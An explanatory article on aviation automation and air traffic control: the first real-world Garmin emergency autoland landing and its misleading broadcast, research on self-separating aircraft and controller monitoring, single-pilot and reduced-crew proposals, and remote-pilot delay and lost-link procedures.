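A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers because its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was moving it to another airport. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency descent mode and then autoland engaged automatically. The software chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

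AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reconstructs the arrival from a recording of the tower frequency. A synthetic voice gave the end of the call sign, announced "pilot incapacitation", and said the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land on runway 30 right in 19 minutes. The aircraft was flying a wide circle first. The tower controller told another pilot about a "nordo" (no-radio) King Air with an emergency and said this other pilot would have to make a full stop. After a later broadcast, the controller told other pilots that the King Air had autoland features and would probably stop on the runway.

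Then the controller called the aircraft itself, saying "King Air, Metro Tower, if you can hear me, any runway, cleared to land," and gave the wind and altimeter setting. The call was sensible because a pilot who took over at the last minute would have had permission to use whichever runway was easiest and the information needed to land on it, although the clearance could not affect the software, which had already announced its runway. When the King Air was two miles from landing, the controller told another pilot that the airport was closed and that nobody knew when it would reopen. The King Air landed at 2:19 p.m. with no injuries and flew to Oklahoma City the next day.

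Both pilots were conscious throughout, according to Buffalo River. Its chief executive, Chris Townsley, said they left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case in January 2026.

The King Air's pilots did try to talk to air traffic control. CBS News quotes one of them saying, "We lost pressurization." Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the same airport, told AIN that he heard the automated broadcasts on 121.5 and then a pilot who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask. That pilot made only a couple of calls. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded one of the King Air's pilots saying that they could communicate only on 121.5. It is not clear whether the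 tower controller heard any of this, but the controller's words "if you can hear me" suggest that the controller did not know anyone was listening.

The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, reported for ABC News that the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published findings by late 2026, so the account of what happened in the cockpit still comes mainly from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew.

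### A cause the software inferred

The message always includes the phrase "pilot incapacitation", whatever triggered the system. The software cannot observe whether a pilot is conscious. In Colorado, it detected low cabin pressure, and nobody cancelled the descent mode or the autoland that followed. The data would have been the same whether the pilots were unconscious or had decided to leave the system alone.

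People who heard the message took it as fact. *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, Ryan's first story for the aviation news site AVweb, reported incapacitation as the cause and was later corrected. ABC News also corrected its story. The mistake made little difference to the tower's most important task, because the runway had to be empty in either case. But a controller who believes the crew is unconscious has less reason to listen for the pilots on other frequencies or ask what they intend. The controller may also be unprepared if the pilots disconnect the system and turn.

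The radio design made the error harder to correct. When someone on board presses the transmit switch, the call goes out on 121.5, and the system then holds back its automated messages for at least 30 seconds. Near the airport, however, the automated messages go out on the airport's own frequency. The pilots' correction therefore went out on 121.5, while the tower controller was working on the airport's frequency, which carried the incorrect message.

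A better message would give the trigger and state what the software cannot determine. "Cabin pressure lost, pilot condition unknown" is four words longer than "pilot incapacitation". After a button press, the message could be "activated by occupant", and after a period of inactivity, "no pilot response". It could also tell controllers that the aircraft will not follow instructions and that anyone on board can be reached on 121.5, but these additions would take up airtime the controller needs to move traffic.

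A controller who assumes incapacitation, the worst of the likely explanations, will clear the runway without wasting time on questions, which supports keeping the present wording. A vaguer message might cause some controllers to wait for clarification that never comes. However, the words "emergency autoland" and a landing time are already enough for the controller to know to clear the runway, and the FAA's five items do not require a cause. Use of the transmit switch would not show whether the pilot is conscious, since the software cannot tell a pilot's voice from a passenger's. The crew would need a way to confirm that they are conscious, such as an on-screen prompt that changes the broadcast.

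Townsley complained of the "binary (all-or-nothing) function of the Garmin emergency systems". The pilots could not take back the radios while autoland flew the aircraft. To change frequency, they would have had to cancel autoland and fly the aircraft themselves in icing conditions. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company designed the system this way because it worried about frantic passengers interfering with the aircraft. Garmin gave less thought to what a conscious pilot would want, such as control of the radios.

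The assumption of an incapacitated crew also allowed regulators to accept lower reliability than they demand of airliners' automatic landing systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that autoland cuts the risk of a crash from 95 percent to 1 percent when the pilot is unconscious. If two conscious pilots would have only a 0.1 percent risk, handing over to autoland makes the flight ten times as dangerous, unless they notice a failure in time to take over. Ice, mountains and the chance of passing out later all raise the pilots' own risk, so the Colorado crew may well have chosen correctly. Nobody outside Garmin and the regulators can calculate whether they did, because Straub would not say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

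Under the FAA's order, controllers are to recommend an alternative if they think it would help the aircraft more. When autoland is active and the crew is conscious, a controller has little basis for recommending that the crew keep the system on or switch it off. The flight manual gives pilots only a general description of how the system works and leaves out the fact that it cannot go around. A controller talking to a pilot on 121.5 could usefully mention this limitation and describe the state of the runway.

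### Since the first landing

Garmin said in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, compared with about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which was the King Air's. One success, with two pilots ready to intervene, is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

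Autoland is becoming available on more types of aircraft. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* lists four models certified in 2026, including the first twin-engine jets, and reports that nearly 250 aircraft received the system as a retrofit. Controllers therefore cannot tell from an aircraft's age whether it has autoland; the King Air in Colorado, for example, dated from 1984.

Garmin has said it is learning from the Colorado landing and looking for improvements, and the FAA has said updated training and procedures may follow. Neither appears to have announced a change to the broadcast or to the pilots' use of the radios. The California company Skyryse announced in March 2026 that it would develop emergency autoland for airplanes and helicopters, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Skyryse has set no date. A helicopter may not need a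 runway, so the FAA's five items, which include a planned landing runway, would need revising to cover helicopters.

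## Aircraft that keep their own separation

In self-separation, the crew rather than the controller is responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic. The crew chooses a route, altitude and speed without asking for a clearance, and onboard software warns of conflicts and suggests ways to resolve them.

American planners took up the idea in the 1990s under the name "free flight". Airlines wanted more direct routes, and the number of aircraft a controller can follow at once limits how many can use a sector. If some aircraft kept their own separation, the sector could hold more. But most designs keep the controller as a backup, so much of the research is about whether controllers can intervene in a conflict they were not managing.

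### What the controller hands over

Self-separation relies on aircraft broadcasting their position and velocity. The software on a self-separating aircraft projects its own path and everyone else's forward, and looks for places where they come too close. For straight paths, if **r** is the other aircraft's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time

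*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between the two aircraft is then |**r** + *t* **v**|.

Suppose Northline 421 is flying north at 33,000 feet under the controller's instructions, and a self-separating aircraft is flying west at the same level. Both are flying at 480 knots. Northline is 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and the other aircraft is 43. According to the formula, they will pass 2.1 miles apart in just over five minutes, and they will break the 5-mile minimum 24 seconds before that. The self-separating crew has to prevent the loss of separation, for example by climbing 1,000 feet. The controller gives no instruction, and Northline's crew may not notice anything.

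The controller still separates managed aircraft (those that fly under instruction) from each other. The controller also organises the arrivals, because someone has to decide the landing order.

In interval keeping, the controller delegates much less to the crew. The controller chooses the order of the aircraft beforehand, then tells the crew which aircraft to follow and how far behind to stay, for example 84 seconds. Software on board calculates the speed needed, and the crew flies at that speed. The controller usually remains responsible for separation.

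Flight crews are well placed to manage the interval because the corrections are small. To drop back 10 seconds over the next 10 minutes, an aircraft flying at 250 knots has to slow by only about 4 knots, and few controllers would want to use radio time for that. Controllers still have to watch the distance, because an interval of 84 seconds is 5.8 nautical miles at 250 knots but only 3.3 miles at 140 knots, which is close to the 3-mile minimum common near airports. A crew can also end up in the wrong place by keeping the correct interval behind the wrong aircraft.

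Pilots already take over separation every day without special equipment. They report seeing another aircraft and agree to stay clear of it, as the Army helicopter's crew did over the Potomac.

### NASA's 2004 simulation

NASA tested self-separation in 2004 with 22 airline pilots and 5 certified controllers. Four controllers each ran one sector of simulated airspace between Amarillo and Dallas, and the fifth assisted them. The airline pilots flew 21 aircraft simulators at two NASA research centres. Pseudo-pilots, who each handled several aircraft at once with help from software, flew the other aircraft. *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace*, by Lee, Prevot and colleagues, describes how self-separation affected the controllers' work.

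A self-separating crew was responsible for conflicts with every other aircraft and had to resolve each one at least 2 minutes before loss of separation. The controller's screen showed a conflict between a self-separating and a managed aircraft only if it was still unresolved 3 minutes before loss of separation. The controller could then ask the crew what it intended, or agree on a solution, but did not have to. The screen never showed conflicts between two self-separating aircraft. The software checked for conflicts between two managed aircraft 15 minutes ahead. Pilots and controllers were not allowed to make any change that would cause a loss of separation within 4 minutes.

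The screen showed self-separating aircraft in a subdued colour, with little more than a call sign and an altitude, to avoid distracting the controllers. These aircraft automatically became managed aircraft again when they reached the point where arrivals descended towards Dallas.

The team compared four conditions. In the first, controllers managed every aircraft. The second had about as much traffic, but roughly a quarter of the aircraft separated themselves. The third and fourth had the same number of managed aircraft as the second, with increasing numbers of self-separating ones. The team ran each condition five times and analysed four of the runs.

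| | All managed | Mixed, same traffic | Mixed, more traffic | Mixed, most traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak aircraft, Amarillo sector | 26 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Peak aircraft, Ardmore sector | 22 | 22 | 32 | 43 |
| Peak aircraft, Wichita Falls sector | 21 | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Peak aircraft, Bowie sector | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Conflicts unresolved at 3 minutes, all sectors | – | 28 | 54 | 88 |
| Losses of separation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

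The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. The ratings were highest when they managed every aircraft, even though there were far fewer aircraft than in the busiest mixed condition. The ratings were lower in the second condition and then stayed roughly level as traffic grew. In every condition, more than 90 percent of both kinds of aircraft met their assigned time, altitude and speed at the arrival point.

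Self-separation was only part of the reason the sectors could hold so much traffic. The usual limit for each of the three high-altitude sectors was about 18 aircraft. Even when controllers managed every aircraft themselves, they handled peaks of 21 to 26 without a planner beside them. Lee and colleagues credit the new ground tools, which predicted conflicts, let controllers try out a route before sending it, and delivered clearances by datalink.

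Late conflicts rose from 28 in the second condition to 54 in the third and 88 in the fourth, but much of the increase came from the simulation setup. Of the 60 additional late conflicts, 58 involved self-separating aircraft flown by pseudo-pilots, who found it harder to resolve conflicts as traffic grew. The airline pilots, who flew one aircraft each, left 15, 19 and 17 conflicts unresolved at 3 minutes. Their total hardly changed, although a self-separating aircraft had nearly twice as many conflicts to resolve in the busiest condition as in the second.

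That is a good result for the pilots, but 17 late conflicts is a lot for a system in which the controller is supposed to see almost none. The counts leave out some runs because of a data-logging fault. If the 12 runs they cover were split evenly among the four conditions, the busiest condition produced about 29 late conflicts in each run of roughly an hour, or about one every two minutes across the four sectors.

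The losses of separation are too few to support a firm conclusion, and their circumstances differed. The count also excludes self-separating aircraft flown by pseudo-pilots. Losses between two managed aircraft did not increase, which suggests that the extra traffic did not stop controllers from separating the aircraft they still managed.

### Why workload and safety ratings diverged

The same controllers who reported less work thought the mixed traffic was less safe. On a scale from 1 (much less safe than managing every aircraft) to 5 (much safer), they rated it 2.25 on average. In paired comparisons, they ranked the all-managed condition safest and the busiest mixed condition least safe.

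Lee and colleagues concluded that controllers used the workload scale to report how much they were doing. Self-separating aircraft needed no handoffs between sectors, check-in calls or clearances, so adding more of them gave controllers little extra to do. A separate rating of traffic complexity did rise from the second condition to the fourth, but stayed below the rating for all-managed traffic.

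In discussions afterwards, the controllers worried that if the software missed a conflict, they would probably miss it too, because the procedures discouraged them from watching self-separating aircraft. When an alert appeared, they often couldn't tell whether the crew was already acting on it, and 2 or 3 minutes felt too late to start making critical decisions. Self-separating traffic also often blocked the level or route that a managed aircraft needed to avoid a conflict. The controllers pointed out that today's rules include spare margin that allows for people's mistakes, and that putting more aircraft into a sector uses it up.

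These complaints show a problem in the design. Self-separating aircraft add work unless the controller can ignore them, but a controller who has been ignoring an aircraft is poorly prepared to help it. Showing more information about each aircraft would help in an emergency, but it would also bring back the workload that self-separation was meant to remove.

The ratings might have been better if every simulated aircraft had had its own pilot, because frequent late conflicts were one of the main things that put the controllers off. But extra pilots would not have addressed the controllers' concern about conflicts that the software misses. The study also didn't measure how much the controllers were monitoring aircraft they weren't responsible for. Lee and colleagues suggested that later studies track controllers' eyes to find out.

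### Active control against passive monitoring

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) measured how accurately and how soon 18 controllers detected potential conflicts in simulated free-flight traffic, as well as their workload and their memory of where aircraft were. The controllers either directed the traffic or only monitored it, at moderate and high density. They were worse at detecting conflicts when they were only monitoring, and worse in heavy traffic.

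This matters for self-separation because a controller who doesn't notice a conflict can't serve as a backup. Metzger and Parasuraman recommended leaving authority over separation with the controller. Their recommendation goes somewhat further than their result, since a less attentive controller may matter little if the aircraft hardly ever miss a conflict. The result does mean that nobody should count the monitoring controller as a full second layer of protection.

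An FAA eye-movement study, *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), suggests why monitoring is hard. Sixteen controllers from 12 American centres each worked four 30-minute exercises in an invented sector. They directed the traffic in two exercises and watched a recording of traffic that an expert had already separated in the other two. One exercise of each kind was busy, with an aircraft entering every minute, and the other had about half as much traffic.

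During each exercise, an experimenter rang the controller's telephone and asked questions such as which of two aircraft was higher. Controllers who were monitoring busy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the current situation as they did in the other three exercises. There was no such difference for questions about what would happen next. Afterwards, the controllers matched labels to aircraft from memory, and they got more right when they had been directing the traffic.

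The controllers did not notice any of this. They rated their workload lower when monitoring and thought they were as aware of the traffic as ever. Basic eye measurements, such as the number and length of their glances, were little help in detecting the problem, though the order in which they scanned the aircraft changed. A controller who is losing track of the traffic may therefore feel comfortable and look attentive.

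An earlier FAA study had found something less comfortable. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, had 10 controllers from the Jacksonville centre work a familiar sector under four sets of rules:

- normal procedures
- direct routes in place of the usual airways
- direct routes, with pilots free to deviate once they had told the controller
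- direct routes, with pilots free to deviate without saying anything

Storms and turbulence gave the simulated pilots 13 to 18 reasons to deviate in each run. The controllers had the ordinary equipment of the time and had to intervene if safety required it. Four times in each run, the experimenters blanked the screen and asked the controllers to mark every aircraft on an empty map. When pilots could deviate, the controllers placed fewer aircraft correctly. In all three free-flight versions, they were also worse at saying which sector an aircraft would enter next.

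The 80 runs produced 13 losses of separation, 7 of them under the rules that let pilots deviate unannounced and 6 under the other three sets of rules combined. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Expert observers thought the controllers performed worse whenever pilots could deviate. The controllers saw no difference in their own performance, which fits what Willems and Truitt found two years later about awareness.

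The studies found different effects on workload. It fell with monitoring in Willems and Truitt's experiment and with mixed traffic in NASA's. In the Jacksonville experiment, it rose on the ratings controllers gave after each run but showed no clear change on those they gave every five minutes. The results probably differ because giving fewer instructions reduces a controller's work, while remaining responsible for less predictable aircraft adds to it. The Jacksonville controllers still had to protect aircraft whose next move they could not predict. Willems and Truitt's controllers had almost nothing to do but watch, and NASA's had handed over responsibility for the self-separating aircraft.

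All these exercises were short, so they may understate the problem. Willems and Truitt point to earlier radar and sonar studies in which attention usually declined only after a long time, such as two hours. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours and lists slower responses among the effects of letting automation handle routine tasks. But practice could reduce the problem. After only a few hours' experience of free flight, some of the Jacksonville controllers began asking each arriving aircraft what it intended to do.

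### Three minutes to intervene

In the earlier example, Northline 421 and the self-separating aircraft are due to pass 2.1 miles apart. If the self-separating aircraft's crew does nothing, an alert appears on the controller's screen 180 seconds before loss of separation. The controller then decides to bring Northline down 1,000 feet. The descent time in the table is based on a rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and the other times are illustrative.

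| Step | Prompt response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 15 s | 45 s |
| Understand the conflict and choose a solution | 25 s | 50 s |
| Ask the other crew what it intends | – | 20 s |
| Give the clearance | 6 s | 6 s |
| Hear the readback | 6 s | 6 s |
| Crew sets the altitude and the aircraft starts down | 10 s | 10 s |
| Descend 1,000 feet | 40 s | 40 s |
| **Total** | **102 s** | **177 s** |
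| **Time left** | **78 s** | **3 s** |

The last four steps take 62 seconds in both columns, and the controller can do little to shorten them. The difference between the columns comes from the first three steps. A controller who is talking to another aircraft may not look at the alert straight away, and then has to work out what it means. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes how controllers do this, based on observations of two controllers at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre. Controllers first compare the two aircraft's altitudes and then their directions. They consider speeds, which is harder, only if both the altitudes and the directions suggest a conflict. After that, the controller has to find a free level for Northline.

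The slow response allows twice as long for this step, consistent with the slower answers Willems and Truitt measured. Answering a telephone question differs from responding to a conflict, so the real delay could be longer or shorter.

With 3 seconds left, any further problem uses up the margin. If another transmission blocks the clearance, having to repeat it delays the descent by perhaps 12 seconds. Northline would then be only about 775 feet below the other aircraft when they came within 5 miles of each other. That is a loss of separation, but the aircraft would not collide, because Northline would be 1,000 feet below before the closest approach. By then, TCAS may be about to issue its own command.

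NASA's rules made the controller's decision harder because they gave the self-separating crew until 2 minutes before loss of separation to act. For the first 60 seconds after the alert, a crew that seemed to be doing nothing could still have been about to manoeuvre. A controller who waits for that deadline has 120 seconds left, 58 more than the last four steps require. A controller who acts at once may tell Northline to descend just as the other crew decides to descend too, and then neither manoeuvre helps. Unlike two TCAS units, a controller and a self-separating crew have to coordinate by radio, and the NASA controllers rated the procedures for this somewhat unacceptable, at 2.3 out of 5.

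An earlier alert would help, and the controllers' own equipment at Maastricht includes a near-term conflict alert that appears up to 6 minutes ahead. But a self-separating crew might be about to resolve many of those conflicts, so the controller would be checking them unnecessarily. NASA had chosen 3 minutes to keep such conflicts off the screen.

### From the aircraft to the ground

By 2012 NASA was also testing another way to deal with the shortage of human attention, in which the controllers' software on the ground, rather than the aircraft's own, finds conflicts, resolves them and sends the clearances by datalink. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) analyses the last part of a larger study on introducing self-separating aircraft. Five FAA front-line managers with current radar qualifications each ran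 a simulated high-altitude sector of the Cleveland centre, and two more acted as supervisors. Over six 40-minute runs, they worked with about twice the traffic levels of the time.

The software could change an aircraft's path without the controller's approval if the change stayed within set limits on delay, turn, altitude and speed. It passed larger changes to the controller, who could also bar it from sending clearances to a particular aircraft. When a conflict was less than 3 minutes away, a separate function could propose a new heading, and at 2 minutes it could send the heading directly to the aircraft. The design could skip the slowest steps in the table because the software did not have to wait for the controller to notice and understand the alert.

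Cabrall and colleagues judged the arrangement successful. They reported that the controllers all met their safety and capacity goals, though some mostly let the software work and others stepped in often. The software was detecting the conflicts, so a passive controller had less to miss, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier findings about monitoring. The study covered only five controllers over six runs, a small basis for judging how such a system would cope in difficult conditions.

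The Maastricht centre is interested in another way of dividing the traffic, in which a ground computer would take complete charge of some flights, beginning with the simple ones, and the controller would direct the rest. De Rooij and colleagues hope this would maintain controllers' skills. But when six controllers tried a version of it in an earlier experiment, they seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had delegated, which made it harder to deal with conflicts between those flights and their own. NASA's controllers had described a similar difficulty with self-separating aircraft.

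Self-separation requires a lot of new equipment on board and works best when most aircraft have it, which gives ground automation a practical advantage. Europe's roadmap for controllers' future roles also puts most of the new automation on the ground. As of late 2026, no country appears to let airliners separate themselves routinely in busy controlled airspace. The closest thing in service is near Dallas, where companies flying small delivery drones have kept them apart since 2024 by sharing flight plans through software, with no controller directing them.

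Interval keeping has come closer to everyday airline use. In the early 2020s, American Airlines equipped Airbus A321s to display nearby traffic and calculate the speeds needed to hold an interval, and tried the procedure with the FAA in the Albuquerque centre's airspace. The procedure does not appear to have become a standard clearance. A controller who wants a crew to take over separation usually still has to ask whether the pilots can see the other aircraft.

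## Single pilots, remote pilots and lost links

An airliner's second pilot checks the first pilot's entries and may catch a radio call that the first missed or misheard. In an emergency, one pilot can fly while the other tells the controller what has failed and where they want to go.

If each pilot missed one radio call in 50, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same call only once in 2,500. The real benefit of a second pilot is smaller, because a cockpit alarm distracts both pilots at once, but a lone pilot has no such backup. Manufacturers and developers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise, flying the whole trip with one pilot, and moving the pilot to the ground.

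### One pilot awake in the cruise

In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, probably outside the cockpit. The pilot at the controls flies, navigates and answers the controller, and wakes the other if the work becomes too much.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared this arrangement with normal two-pilot flying, scenario by scenario, in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. For the experiments, they assumed that the resting pilot is away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing.

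They expected a lone pilot to have more work when the controller calls, and to be more likely to miss something important or fail to report it. They suggested that datalink might have to be compulsory, because text reduces mishearing and leaves a record for a pilot who was asleep. But a lone pilot can still misread a message, and has no second reader who might notice the mistake. Having two pilots doesn't guarantee that one will notice, since both misread the conditional climb over the Pacific in 1999.

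The second pilot cannot help immediately after waking. According to earlier research, sleep inertia, the grogginess after sleep, can last up to 35 minutes. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time. Rutten and colleagues concluded that a pilot in this state should not fly or take part in decisions. In one experiment, though, most participants struggled to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the waking pilot is the captain.

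In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. On a real flight, the controller might already have cleared a path towards the wrong airport.

Lone pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower, but 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Controllers may therefore have more reason to worry about unanswered calls than about overloaded pilots.

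The same experiment found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest. However, the resting pilot had been awake and in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire started, so the result does not show how a lone pilot would cope while the other was still asleep.

If the only pilot at the controls collapses, the autopilot keeps flying but nobody answers the radio. A 1971 study found that pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. If a cabin crew member checks on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay is seven and a half minutes, assuming the collapse is equally likely at any moment. At 480 knots, an aircraft flies 12 nautical miles in 90 seconds and 60 in seven and a half minutes. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

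The controller may be the first to notice that the pilot is incapacitated, but only if the controller has a reason to call. The controller can then try the emergency frequency, ask another crew to relay a message, and keep traffic away from the aircraft's expected route. Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would monitor the pilot automatically, but gave no details. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

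Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that this arrangement is as safe as two-pilot flying. They named incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. They lacked details of the manufacturers' planned systems, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether a future cockpit could solve these problems.

### One pilot for the whole flight

If the only pilot on board cannot answer the controller, someone on the ground or the aircraft's own software has to. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains that today's airliner cockpits allow one pilot to finish the flight if the other falls ill. By the same rule, a single-pilot airliner has to be able to finish the flight with no pilot, supported by an assistant on the ground. Designers therefore have to build most of a pilotless aircraft to remove one pilot. The controller also needs to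 know when command has passed to the ground.

The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA and FAA experiment that tested what happens without such new equipment. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator with a present-day cockpit. They flew as a normal crew, as a crew with one pilot resting, or alone. The resting pilot wore a device that blocked the sights and sounds of the flight, and could return when the other pilot asked. Six of the seven scenarios included a problem, such as a hydraulic leak.

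NASA's 2017 paper on the results reported significantly higher workload for single pilots than for two-pilot crews, and worse ratings of safety and performance. But pilots in every arrangement overcame the failures. On normal flights, workload ratings were almost as high for two pilots as for one, although a questionnaire afterwards showed a difference. Each arrangement had only a small group of crews, so rare failures are easy to miss. The experiment is good evidence against simply removing a pilot from today's 737, but it did not test the automation that manufacturers want to add.

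Some of that automation would take over the second pilot's checking. One assistant reviewed by Causse and colleagues, the Cognitive Shadow, learns how a pilot decides whether to abandon a landing and warns when a decision doesn't fit the pattern. In a trial with three pilots, it predicted an individual pilot's choices with about 89 percent accuracy. A warning based on the pilot's own habits could catch a lapse, but it would probably miss a mistake the pilot makes regularly, which a second pilot with different habits might notice.

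Another assistant, IPAS, from the German aerospace centre DLR, suggests routes and diversion airports. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, pilots wanted to know why it made a recommendation and what its limits were. A lone pilot may have to judge that explanation while the controller waits for an answer. NASA has also tested tools for a dispatcher who would help a single pilot from the ground.

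Business jets provide some real experience of single-pilot flying. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets built for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of smaller Citations flown by one pilot. The comparison covers 18 years and relies on assumptions about who was on board. It does not measure the effect of a second pilot, because every flight in it had only one. The FAA also found poor training and falsified records among the exemption holders, which may explain part of the difference.

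### Manufacturers, unions and a paused rule

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine single-pilot airline flying, according to the Bosnian-language Forbes BiH article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus and Cathay Pacific set up Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. Supporters argue that little happens during cruise, that airlines are short of pilots, and that cockpit crews have already shrunk from five people to two.

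The savings are less certain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators extend the hours a crew may work, and found no sign of such a change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, believes the purpose of the idea is to extend those hours. If the association is right, the commercial case depends on a rule change that the safety study did not assume.

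*Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, by the North American pilots' union ALPA, cites the NASA experiment as evidence that flying alone raises workload enough to compromise safety. The ratings support that concern, but the union's conclusion is stronger than the result, since the single pilots did deal with the failures. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, said EASA's study validated pilots' concerns but was "not a final verdict", in a statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

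*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) then listed the rulemaking task, now about "smart cockpits", as on hold at the end of October 2025. EASA appears not to have decided to restart it since. It wants evidence that the new technology improves safety with two pilots before anyone considers removing one.

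Work on AI in the cockpit continues despite that pause. The same plan includes a separate task on trustworthy AI, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

### A pilot on the other end of a delay

When an aircraft has a remote pilot and nobody on board, the controller still talks to a person, but the aircraft may relay the conversation. Its radio receives the controller's call and sends it over a data link to the pilot's ground station, and the pilot's readback returns the same way. The pilot's commands to the aircraft also travel over a data link.

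If the link uses a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and down. Encoding and ground networks add to the delay. In the following example, the total delay is 1.2 seconds each way. Both pilots take 1.5 seconds to start replying, 4 seconds to read back a new heading and 3 seconds to enter it. Times run from the controller's last word.

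| Event | Pilot on board | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot hears the last word | 0 s | 1.2 s |
| Pilot starts the readback | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Controller hears it start | 1.5 s | 3.9 s |
| Pilot finishes the readback | 5.5 s | 6.7 s |
| Pilot finishes entering the heading | 8.5 s | 9.7 s |
| Aircraft receives the command | 8.5 s | 10.9 s |

The turn starts 2.4 seconds late. At 250 knots, the aircraft covers 0.17 nautical miles in that time. This distance is small compared with a 3-mile separation minimum, but it may matter if the controller is already correcting a mistake.

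The silence on the radio can also lead to colliding transmissions. Another pilot who starts a call between 1.5 and 3.9 seconds after the controller's last word hears a free frequency, but the remote pilot starts the readback before hearing that call. If other calls began at random, one every 10 seconds on average, the chance of a collision in this 2.4-second window would be 1 − *e*^(−2.4/10), or about 21 percent. The real figure should be lower because pilots normally wait for a readback, but after a long silence some may assume that none is coming.

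Comstock, Ghatas and colleagues at NASA tested one-way voice delays of 0, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8 seconds in a 2015 simulation of airspace around Dallas–Fort Worth. Seven recently retired controllers handled moderate traffic with 14 staged encounters an hour between remotely piloted and crewed aircraft. With the longer delays, the controllers changed their strategy and the flow of their radio calls. This suggests that controllers can adapt, though this takes some attention. The study was too small, and its traffic too light, to establish a safe limit on delay for a busy frequency.

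A ground connection between the remote pilot and a radio near the controller would avoid the satellite delay for voice. A private telephone line cannot fully replace the radio, because other crews need to hear the conversation. A faster voice connection also does not speed up the commands to the aircraft.

### When the link fails

When the link is lost, the remote pilot can no longer command the aircraft, and the controller cannot steer it either. Unlike with emergency autoland, though, the operator has usually told the authorities beforehand what the aircraft will do. Suppose a cargo aircraft, Heron 6, is flying at 16,000 feet and 180 knots in American airspace when its link fails.

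1. The software waits, here for 30 seconds, in case the link returns. Heron 6 continues on its last command for 1.5 nautical miles.
2. The transponder switches to code 7400, which in the United States means a lost link. The radio-failure code, 7600, would only show that the pilot could not talk.
3. The remote pilot telephones the control centre to confirm the failure and the aircraft's planned route. If the voice relay has failed too, the telephone may be the only way to reach the controller.
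4. The controller finds the lost-link procedure, which the operator submitted when applying for permission to fly. It gives the route and altitude, any place where the aircraft will circle, and where it will land or end the flight.
5. Heron 6 turns towards a circling point 12 miles away and reaches it in four minutes. The controller keeps other aircraft off its path, for example by stopping an airliner's descent at 17,000 feet, and warns the next sector.
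6. If the link returns, the pilot should speak to the controller before changing course, because the controller has arranged the traffic around the programmed route.

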